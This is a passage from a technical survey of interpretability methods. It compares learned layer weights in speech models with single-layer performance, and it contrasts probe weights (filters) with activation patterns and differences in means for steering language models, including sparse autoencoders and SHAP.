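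Some papers correct the weights afterwards. *DC-Spin* (2024) rescales each weight by the average length of the layer's vectors. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (2024) compares networks that transform each layer with a trained matrix before weighting it, so it multiplies each weight by the size of that matrix. These corrections help, but the length of a layer's vectors doesn't measure how much they vary. If every vector contains the same large constant, the vectors are long, but the constant carries no information about the input.

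Normalising the layers before training is cleaner, provided that nothing rescales them afterwards. In *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go*, Abdelkhalik (2026) builds a recogniser for Gulf Arabic on a frozen speech network. The system normalises each layer, multiplies it by its own trained matrix and then takes the weighted sum. This design is reasonable for recognition, but the matrices can rescale the layers, so any set of positive weights could give the same mixture.

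### Similar layers and interchangeable weights

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it received, so neighbouring layers are often similar. If layers 2 and 3 were exact copies, the mixture would depend only on the sum of their weights:

| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | $0.4h_1 + 0.6h_2$ |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | $0.4h_1 + 0.6h_2$ |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | $0.4h_1 + 0.6h_2$ |

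In the second row, layer 1 appears most important, although the vector that layers 2 and 3 share makes up more of the mixture. Abdelkhalik's system accidentally contains such a pair of identical layers. Because of how a software library returns the layers, one of the system's six inputs was a second copy of the network's output instead of the raw last layer.

Real layers are only approximate copies of one another, but their learned weights can still vary a great deal between training runs. Xiao and Vu (2026), in *Layer-Wise Decision Fusion for Fake Audio Detection Using XLS-R*, trained the same weighted-sum model five times to detect synthetic speech, changing only the random seed. In each run, a few layers received most of the weight, but those layers differed between runs. The error rate on test data from the same collection hardly changed, at 7.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage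 points. A single run would therefore have given a clear but largely arbitrary picture of which layers matter.

Smooth weights are not necessarily more trustworthy, because they may show only that neighbouring layers resemble each other. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports that the weights mostly form clean curves from layer to layer, although the classifier is not given the order of the layers, and concludes that the network gradually adds and removes useful information. But similar layers also receive similar gradients, so if their weights start out equal, training will move them in nearly the same way.

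### The SUPERB team's test

Yang and colleagues tested the weights after removing the effect of scale. They normalised every layer, trained the weighted sum again and compared the new weights with how well single layers performed. To save computation, they trained task models only on the odd-numbered layers. If the weights show where the information is, better layers should have larger weights. These are the rank correlations for five tasks:

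| Task | Correlation between weight and single-layer performance |
|---|---|
| Speech enhancement (removing noise) | 0.71 |
| Speaker identification | 0.49 |
| Phoneme recognition | 0.39 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.37 |
| Voice conversion | −0.69 |

Yang and colleagues found that in both networks they plotted, the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the layer with the largest weight was not the best layer for speaker identification. They conclude that layer weights are unreliable for interpreting how information flows through a network.

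In voice conversion, the better layers tended to have smaller weights. The task is to make any speaker sound like a particular target speaker, but the system trains only on recordings of the target. Layers that retain details of the voice help it reproduce those recordings, but when someone else speaks, the same details carry that person's voice into the result. This probably explains the negative correlation, because the weights reflect what helped in training, while the system is tested on converting other speakers.

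Work on speech enhancement also suggests that the weights are informative. Hung, Fu and colleagues (2022) found in *Boosting Self-Supervised Embeddings for Speech Enhancement* that layers whose activations change more when noise is added receive larger weights, with correlations of at least 0.85. They left out the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0, which an earlier paper had described as peculiar.

Even informative weights apply only to the objective that produced them. Han, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement*, found that training for sound quality puts most of the weight on layer 0, although phonetic information peaks in layers 9 to 11. Training the weights to predict phonemes instead moved most of the weight to the upper layers. With these weights, a speech recogniser made fewer errors on the cleaned-up recordings for two of the three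 networks, but one measure of sound quality worsened for all three.

### A second test with higher correlations

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, made the same kind of comparison and found a mean rank correlation of 0.66 over ten combinations of task and network, which means that the weights put roughly three quarters of all pairs of layers in the right order. They also used canonical correlation analysis to score each layer by how strongly linear combinations of its activations correlate with the identity of the spoken words. This score does not involve the task, but its mean correlation with performance was 0.90, which corresponds to about 86% of pairs in the right order.

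The conflict with Yang and colleagues is smaller than it looks from the numbers. Pasad and colleagues compared only tasks that concern what someone says, namely recognising phonemes or words and classifying the intention behind a command. They included no tasks that concern the speaker's identity or emotion, and none that produce audio, as voice conversion does. Phoneme recognition is the only task in both tests.

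The calculations probably differ too. Pasad and colleagues computed a correlation for each combination and then averaged. The *p*-values in Yang and colleagues' paper are too small to come from the dozen or so layers they tested in one network, which suggests that they pooled the layers of several networks. Pooling can lower the correlation even when the weights rank each network's layers well. Suppose two networks have the same set of 12 weights, which rank the layers perfectly within each network, but every layer of the first network performs better than every layer of the second. The pooled correlation is then only about 0.5. Pooling could therefore explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a value of −0.69.

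Both groups draw similar conclusions. Pasad and colleagues call the weights relatively unreliable and compare them to attention weights over words. Their result supports using the weights as a rough guide for tasks about speech content, but not for identifying a particular layer.

Neither test shows that the weights misrepresent the task model. A layer that performs poorly alone may still deserve its weight if it adds something the others lack. Tenney and colleagues said that the weights show which layers are most relevant in combination. Single-layer performance shows what a task model can extract from one layer, which is closer to what people mean when they ask which layer contains the information.

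### Training on one layer at a time

Yang and colleagues recommend training a separate task model on each layer. For a network with 24 layers, this takes 24 task models instead of one. Hurt and Yang (2026), in *Which Layer to Trust?*, reduced the cost by running each recording through the frozen network once and passing the results to all the task models. They did this for the detection of synthetic singing with two speech networks. One of them, XEUS, has 19 layers and gave these average error rates on new types of fakes:

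| Input to the detector | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 9.5% |
| Layer with the lowest error on development data (layer 8) | 9.8% |
| Learned mixture of all layers | 8.8% |
| Best layer on the test data (layer 10) | 7.5% |

The best single layer beats the mixture, but Hurt and Yang could identify it only from the test results. Choosing a layer on the development data, as one would in practice, would have given worse results than the mixture. The development data contained the same types of fakes as the training data, and layers 3 to 12 had similar error rates on it, between 1.2% and 1.7%. On new types of fakes, the same layers ranged from 7.5% to 15.1%. With the other network, XLS-R, the layer chosen on the development data had an error rate 4.1 points higher than the best layer.

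The mixture's weights were of some use here, since most of them fell on layers 6 to 12, a range that includes layer 10, and the last layer received only 0.014. The best layer also depended on the conditions. When the test recordings contained reverberation, the upper layers of XEUS caught up with the middle ones, while the best layers of XLS-R were lower than they were without it.

Other comparisons give mixed results. In *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), the best single layer performs at least as well as the weighted sum on most tasks. In *PRiSM* (2026), the weighted sum does better than the last layer on some tasks and worse on others. A poor result from a single layer can also reflect a training failure. Pasad and colleagues report that speech recognisers built on layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 model never converged, although these layers contained a decent amount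 of phonetic information. Their canonical correlation analysis avoids this problem and needs far less computation, but the researcher has to know which property to look for.

### Removing layers

The removal test for words and patches can also show, without retraining, whether a trained task model depends on a layer. Because neighbouring layers are often similar, a thorough test has to remove groups of layers as well as single ones.

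Removing a layer from the network itself is a different test, because all later layers then receive different input. *Speech Block Influence* (2026) scores the layers of language models that process speech to decide which ones to remove. In the part of the model that generates text, the paper's own score only selected layers numbered 10 or higher for removal, in line with earlier findings that deeper layers are the most redundant. But a redundant layer that passes on its input almost unchanged still contains nearly all the information in the previous layer, so a task model trained on it may do very well.

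### Weights that change with the input

*Time vs. Layer* (2026) rates the speech of people with dysarthria, a disorder that affects articulation, using attention weights over the layers of wav2vec 2.0. These weights vary with the recording, so they can show that one recording needs different layers from another, which fixed weights can't. For most of the rated features, the weights favoured the first and last layers when speech was unaffected, and moved towards the middle and later layers when speech was severely affected. The paper interprets the weights as showing where the model gets its information. The problems of scale and redundancy remain, although scale explains a shift between recordings less easily than it explains a large weight on one layer.

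Such weights can also reflect the researchers' choices. *VARAN* (Diatlova, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) gives every layer its own task model and combines the predictions using weights that depend on the input. During training, a penalty pulls these weights towards a preset distribution over the layers, which the researchers select by trying several, so the final weights partly reproduce that distribution. In one comparison, which also adapted the speech network slightly, emotion recognition accuracy rose from 66% with fixed weights to 72%. For transcribing speech, the same network did slightly better with its last layer alone.

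Flexible methods also need more data. Shih and Harwath (2024), in *Interface Design for Self-Supervised Speech Models*, compared ways of merging the 13 layers of HuBERT Base for speech recognition in 13 languages:

| Method | Trained constants | Error, 10 minutes of training speech | Error, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 13 | 42.9% | 35.2% |
| Input-dependent attention over layers | 5.5 million | 48.4% | 33.9% |
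| Convolution over layers | 4.4 million | 41.5% | 33.9% |

The convolution applies small trained filters to groups of neighbouring layers until a single vector remains. In a later paper, *Unifying Model and Layer Fusion for Speech Foundation Models* (2025), it beat the weighted sum in 19 of 20 comparisons on four smaller speech networks, possibly because a convolution can subtract one layer from another, which a sum with positive weights cannot do. However, the convolution has no single weight per layer, so researchers have to test the layers separately to find out which ones hold the information.

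## Linear probes and feature directions in language models

A classifier trained on a single layer shows how well that layer predicts a property. Researchers who study language models often go further and treat the classifier's weights as the model's own representation of the property. In a transformer, each layer represents each token by a hidden state *h*, a list of up to several thousand numbers. A linear probe computes the weighted sum $w^\top h$ to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. A brain decoder computes the same kind of sum from electrode signals, so the distinction between filters and patterns also applies to probes. In language models, researchers can also add a vector to the hidden state and observe what the model does, a test that is rarely possible in a brain.

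### How a probe's weights became "the direction"

Many researchers assume that a model represents each concept as a vector and that the hidden state is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give this as one way to formalise the linear representation hypothesis. A linear probe also has a direction, *w*, perpendicular to the boundary between its two classes. This direction need not be the same as the concept's vector, but the two are sometimes equated. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for instance, describes the vector perpendicular to the boundary between true and false statements as corresponding to the "truth direction".

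However, the vector that a concept adds is an activation pattern, while *w* is an extraction filter. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe how the two can differ. If the truth direction is not perpendicular to the direction of an unrelated feature, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature. The decoder in the heartbeat example had to cancel the heartbeat in the same way.

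The distinction between patterns and filters also appears in Zhang and McCoy's hypothesis that models bind contents to positions. Under this hypothesis, a model represents the sequence 2, 1, 7 as a sum of three products, each of a number's vector and its position's vector. Multiplying this sum by an "unbinding" vector recovers the second number, because the unbinding vector's product is 1 with the second position's vector and 0 with every other position's vector. The position vector is a pattern, and the unbinding vector is the matching filter. Probes that Zhang and McCoy constructed from such vectors performed comparably to trained ones.

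### Adding a filter and adding a pattern

Adding a vector to the hidden state to change a model's output is called steering. Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions and represents truth *s* and formality *f*:

$$h = s\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + f\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

As in the heartbeat example, the probe for truth has the weights *w* = (1, −1), and the pattern of truth is *a* = (1, 0). Adding a vector of length 1 in either direction has these effects:

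| Added vector | Probe's output | Truth | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| along *w*: (0.71, −0.71) | +1.41 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| along *a*: (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Adding a vector along *w* raises the probe's output more than adding any other vector of the same length. But it also makes the hidden state less formal, which affects any later layer that depends on formality, whereas adding *a* changes only truth.

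Later layers may also use different dimensions from the probe. Suppose a concept appears equally strongly in two dimensions, but the first is much less noisy. The probe's weights *w* might be (1, 0.01), while the pattern *a* is (1, 1). If the next layer uses only the second dimension, adding a vector of length 1 along *w* changes the input it uses by 0.01, whereas adding one along *a* changes it by 0.71. Adding the pattern imitates the average change that accompanies the concept, so it works without knowing which dimensions the next layer uses.

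Adding a filter works well if the model uses that filter. A language model's last step scores each possible next token by multiplying the hidden state by that token's row of weights. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes this row as the direction that promotes the token. It is the most efficient vector for raising the token's score, just as *w* is for the probe's output. But a researcher's probe need not resemble any filter in the model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that the dimensions that detect a concept barely overlap with those that drive the corresponding output.

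### The difference in means as a pattern

For linear discriminant analysis, the activation pattern is proportional to the difference in means between the two classes. Most probes use logistic regression instead, but there the result is similar. Without a penalty, training stops when the errors $y - p$ are uncorrelated with every dimension of the hidden state, where *y* is the label and *p* the predicted probability. This means that

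$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(h, p).$$

The left side is proportional to the difference in means. The right side is like the pattern but uses the probability in place of the raw score $w^\top h$. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the right side and the pattern are exactly proportional.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how close they are in practice. They had two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, solve problems from 25 tasks by writing out intermediate steps. They then took hidden states from these steps and inserted them, one at a time, into a prompt that asked for the answer directly. If the model now answered correctly, they labelled the inserted state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". For each task and three layers of each model, they trained a probe to predict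 this label, which gave 150 probes. The table shows median cosines, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular:

| Vectors compared | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference in means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights from different training sets | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Patterns from different training sets | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first row is expected from the derivation, especially since Mehrafarin and Konstas computed all the vectors on each probe's own training data. The second row confirms that weights and patterns point in very different directions, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from noise cancellation, because unequal variances can also lower the cosine. For example, equal weights on two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 1 and 100 give a cosine of only 0.71. The last two rows compare the least similar pair among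 five versions of each probe. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on independent samples would probably agree less.

Mehrafarin and Konstas built steering directions from means, citing the difference between weights and patterns. For each question, they separately averaged the recovering states ($c^+$) and the failed states ($c^-$), then rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt towards $c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for LLaMA and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, above the 69% and 77% that the models reached by writing out their steps.

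This experiment did not compare the means with the probes' weights, so it doesn't show that the weights would have done worse. It didn't test the ordinary difference $c^+ - c^-$ either, and rotating towards $c^+$ alone gave 80% and 82%. Part of the success follows from the labels, since recovering states are defined as those that produce the right answer when inserted. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all questions of a task, accuracy was no better than with the direct prompt.

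### Truth directions and concept vectors

Marks and Tegmark had already used both kinds of vector with simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They classified new statements from the same distribution with a filter, which they computed by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse covariance. They used the difference in means itself to intervene. They report that difference-in-means probes were about as accurate as other probes, but that the difference-in-means directions had more influence on the model's output. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) also concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that makes a model's text more truthful.

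*MURANO* (2026), which presents a software package for such experiments, repeated the intervention on a LLaMA-2 model. Adding the difference in means to false statements moved the model's answer 88% of the way to its usual answer for true ones, and subtracting it from true statements moved the answer 98% of the way in the other direction. The original figures were 85% and 97%. This confirms that the difference in means can change the model's answers, but not that it does so more effectively than a probe's weights.

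A difference in means also includes anything else that varies with the label. In the statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the larger LLaMA-2-70B model assigned to the text. In negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the correlation was −0.63. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on both kinds together so that the effect of probability would partly cancel. MURANO's intervention used a direction from such a mixture.

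Researchers studying image networks use a similar tool, the concept activation vector, which is usually the weight vector of a linear classifier for a concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that distractors pull these vectors away from the true concept direction and that pattern-based vectors align with it more closely. It also found that pattern-based vectors help in measuring how sensitive a prediction is to a concept and in correcting models that rely on artefacts in their training data.

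### Comparing directions at equal side effects

A comparison of steering directions is unfair if one of them disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. They compared a whole family of directions,

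$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the hidden states within the classes. As with ridge regression for brain decoders, a larger λ moves the direction from the noise-cancelling filter towards the difference in means.

For both concepts in all three models, detection worked best when λ was close to τ, the average within-class variance. The AUROC there was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best at larger λ. The table shows steering effects relative to the difference in means. In the last column, the probe and the steering test used the same texts.

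| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ | λ = τ, same texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.54 |

For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe has a much weaker effect than the difference in means in LLaMA and Qwen. For sentiment, directions between the two extremes steer best, but with the same texts this advantage disappears in LLaMA and Gemma and shrinks in Qwen. Gemma's value of 1.30 mainly reflects a weaker difference in means, whose effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 in that test.

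Sadeghi and Becker could predict most of this from the angle between each direction and the difference in means. At λ = τ the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the side-effect limit let them push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. If only the component along the difference in means affects the output, a cosine of 0.25 and a push of 1.5 should give 0.25 × 1.5 ≈ 0.38 of the difference in means' effect. Across the whole family, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00, but they underestimated several, including those of the intermediate directions for sentiment.

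Filters and patterns also require different rules for transfer to another model. Suppose a second model has the same hidden states, except that one dimension is ten times as large. The pattern's entry for that dimension must be multiplied by ten, and the filter's divided by ten. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred differences in means had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own. Sadeghi and Becker call this a tendency because their preset criteria left nine of the twelve comparisons inconclusive.

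### Accurate probes with no effect on the model

A direction can predict a property almost perfectly and yet have no effect when researchers intervene on it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why this happens in least-squares probes. Along each principal direction of the hidden states, the probe's weight is

$$\frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

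where *n* is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty. Without a penalty, a direction with very little variance can receive a huge weight. Two invented directions show the effect:

| Variance | Covariance with target | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ/*n* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.10 |

The unpenalised probe points almost entirely along the second direction.

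Emneby and colleagues trained probes to predict people's birth years from the hidden states of Llama-2-7B. They then took two people, replaced the first person's value along the probe's direction with the second's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to the second person's. For comparison, they trained another direction specifically to succeed in this test.

| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error after intervention | Angle to trained direction |
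|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Best ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probe had the smallest prediction error, but intervening with it left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. An intermediate penalty worked best, as in Sadeghi and Becker's results for sentiment. Emneby and colleagues had to use interventions to find it, because the prediction error on the training data only increased with the penalty.

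However, their test changed hidden states by different amounts along different directions. Hidden states varied so little along the least-squares direction that swapping two people's values there typically changed the hidden state less than one-thirteenth as much as swapping them along the best ridge direction. The experiment shows that natural variation along the least-squares direction hardly affects the output, but it didn't test larger changes along that direction.

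### Evidence that complicates the picture

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) appears to be a counterexample, but it may not have tested the plain difference in means. Its experiment steers a model that has received conflicting instructions, such as one to write in JSON and another to write in plain text. Adding the average of four logistic-regression probes raised the success score from 0.132 to 0.530. The "IID mass-mean" direction reached only 0.156, although it separated the classes best. In Marks and Tegmark's paper, the probe with that name includes the inverse covariance. If the name means the same here, the experiment compared different filters with each other.

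The difference in means also fails for some behaviours. It can be computed for any two sets of prompts, even if the model does not represent the distinction along a single direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested such vectors on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Steering was more reliable when the differences within individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were well separated along the difference in means.

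Some researchers use one vector to detect a behavior and another to steer it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), for example, trains a logistic-regression probe to detect whether a model will call an external tool, but adds the difference-in-means vector to encourage or suppress the call.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for one property that a researcher has labelled. A sparse autoencoder finds many features without labels, by learning to reproduce hidden states from a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time. A common version is

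$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each row of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ acts as a filter that determines how active a feature is, and each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ acts as a pattern, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstructed hidden state. In the example with truth and formality, the encoder rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) and the decoder columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) reproduce the hidden state exactly, as long as neither quantity is negative.

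A sparse autoencoder's decoder is a forward model that computes data from signals, so its weights are patterns. In neuroimaging, "decoder" has the opposite meaning and refers to a backward model, whose weights are filters that compute signals from data.

The decoder closely matches activation patterns. For fixed feature activations *z*, the decoder with the smallest squared error is the regression of the hidden states *h* on the features, $\mathrm{Cov}(h, z)\,\Sigma_z^{-1}$. This is the activation pattern formula with *z* as the estimated signals, and it holds even though the encoder is nonlinear. Actual decoders only approximate it, partly because training often fixes the length of each column.

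### SHAP on sparse-autoencoder features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether importance scores for sparse-autoencoder features predict the effects of interventions. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a logistic-regression probe to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative from these features, then used SHAP to explain the probe's output.

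To measure a feature's effect on GPT-2 itself, they encoded the hidden state, increased one feature and decoded the result. They then recorded how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word had changed. These are the rank correlations over 116 features:

| Score | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Average SHAP value | 0.26 | −0.05 |

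Only the 0.41 and the 0.26 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

SHAP probably failed to predict direction because the signs of its values depended mostly on sampling noise. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average in the evaluation sentences and its average in a background sample. The 2,000 evaluation sentences and the 100 background sentences were random samples from the same collection, so this difference is mostly noise. The noise tends to be larger for features that vary more, so the size of the SHAP value still roughly reflects weight times variability. Xie and Al-Moubayed also increased features by more if they normally reached higher values, which may have helped SHAP predict the size of the effect.

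Even a noise-free SHAP value can have the wrong sign for this test. If a feature has a weight of 2 and an average of 0.3 but is inactive in a sentence, its SHAP value is 2 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.6, because its absence lowers the probe's score. The intervention always increased the feature, which raises the score in this example. A weight is the change in the probe's score per unit increase in the feature, so it always has the correct sign for the probe. The correlation of 0.41 shows that GPT-2 tended to respond in the same direction as the probe.

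Each intervention changed the hidden state along a decoder column, which is a pattern. The experiment used the probe's weights only to predict the effect, so the result does not show that filters steer better than patterns. The comparison also left out each feature's difference in means. With sparse features, a probe may have less shared noise to cancel, which would bring its weights closer to the pattern, but the experiment did not test this.

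The evidence for the weights is also fragile. Their correlation with the direction of the effect averaged 0.32 across ten random draws of 20 features, but was not significant in any draw after correction. Xie and Al-Moubayed also added a clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence and tested how well SHAP and the weights identified the features whose activation changed. SHAP's AUROC was 0.79, against 0.61 for the weights, which are the same for every sentence. When the researchers deleted a sentiment word instead, both methods performed close to chance.

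### What a probe detects and what the model uses

A probe can also be accurate because it detects something correlated with the property. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, hidden states from early in the written steps were recovering more often than later ones, so a probe might only have learned to recognise position. To check this, they trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. These reached an average AUROC of 0.55 for LLaMA and 0.53 for Qwen, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for the real probes, so position alone cannot explain the real probes' accuracy.

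Control tasks of this kind make it more credible that the hidden state contains the information, but neither they nor accuracy on new data can test whether later layers use it. Emneby and colleagues showed this for accuracy with a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. Their least-squares probe predicted held-out examples about ten times more accurately than the best ridge probe, yet intervening on it had almost no effect. When the least-squares probe was fitted to all possible short sequences, 92% of its squared weight was on one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, which is probably rounding error.

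A model can use information that a linear probe misses. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a transformer to do division in modular arithmetic and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The model was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. They argue that probes usually work because ordinary transformers pass information through linear steps, which require it to be linearly readable. But such a step determines only which filter the model applies. Treating that filter's direction as the feature's own also requires assuming that other features are nearly perpendicular to it.

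Interventions also need controls, because almost any sufficiently large push changes a model's output. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. On questions that LLaMA had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering along the difference in means raised the share of these answers by 44 percentage points, compared with 7 for a random direction with the same side effect. An intervention can also push hidden states to values that never occur naturally, activating parts of the model that ordinary inputs don't. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by inserting only values that the model had produced for another person.
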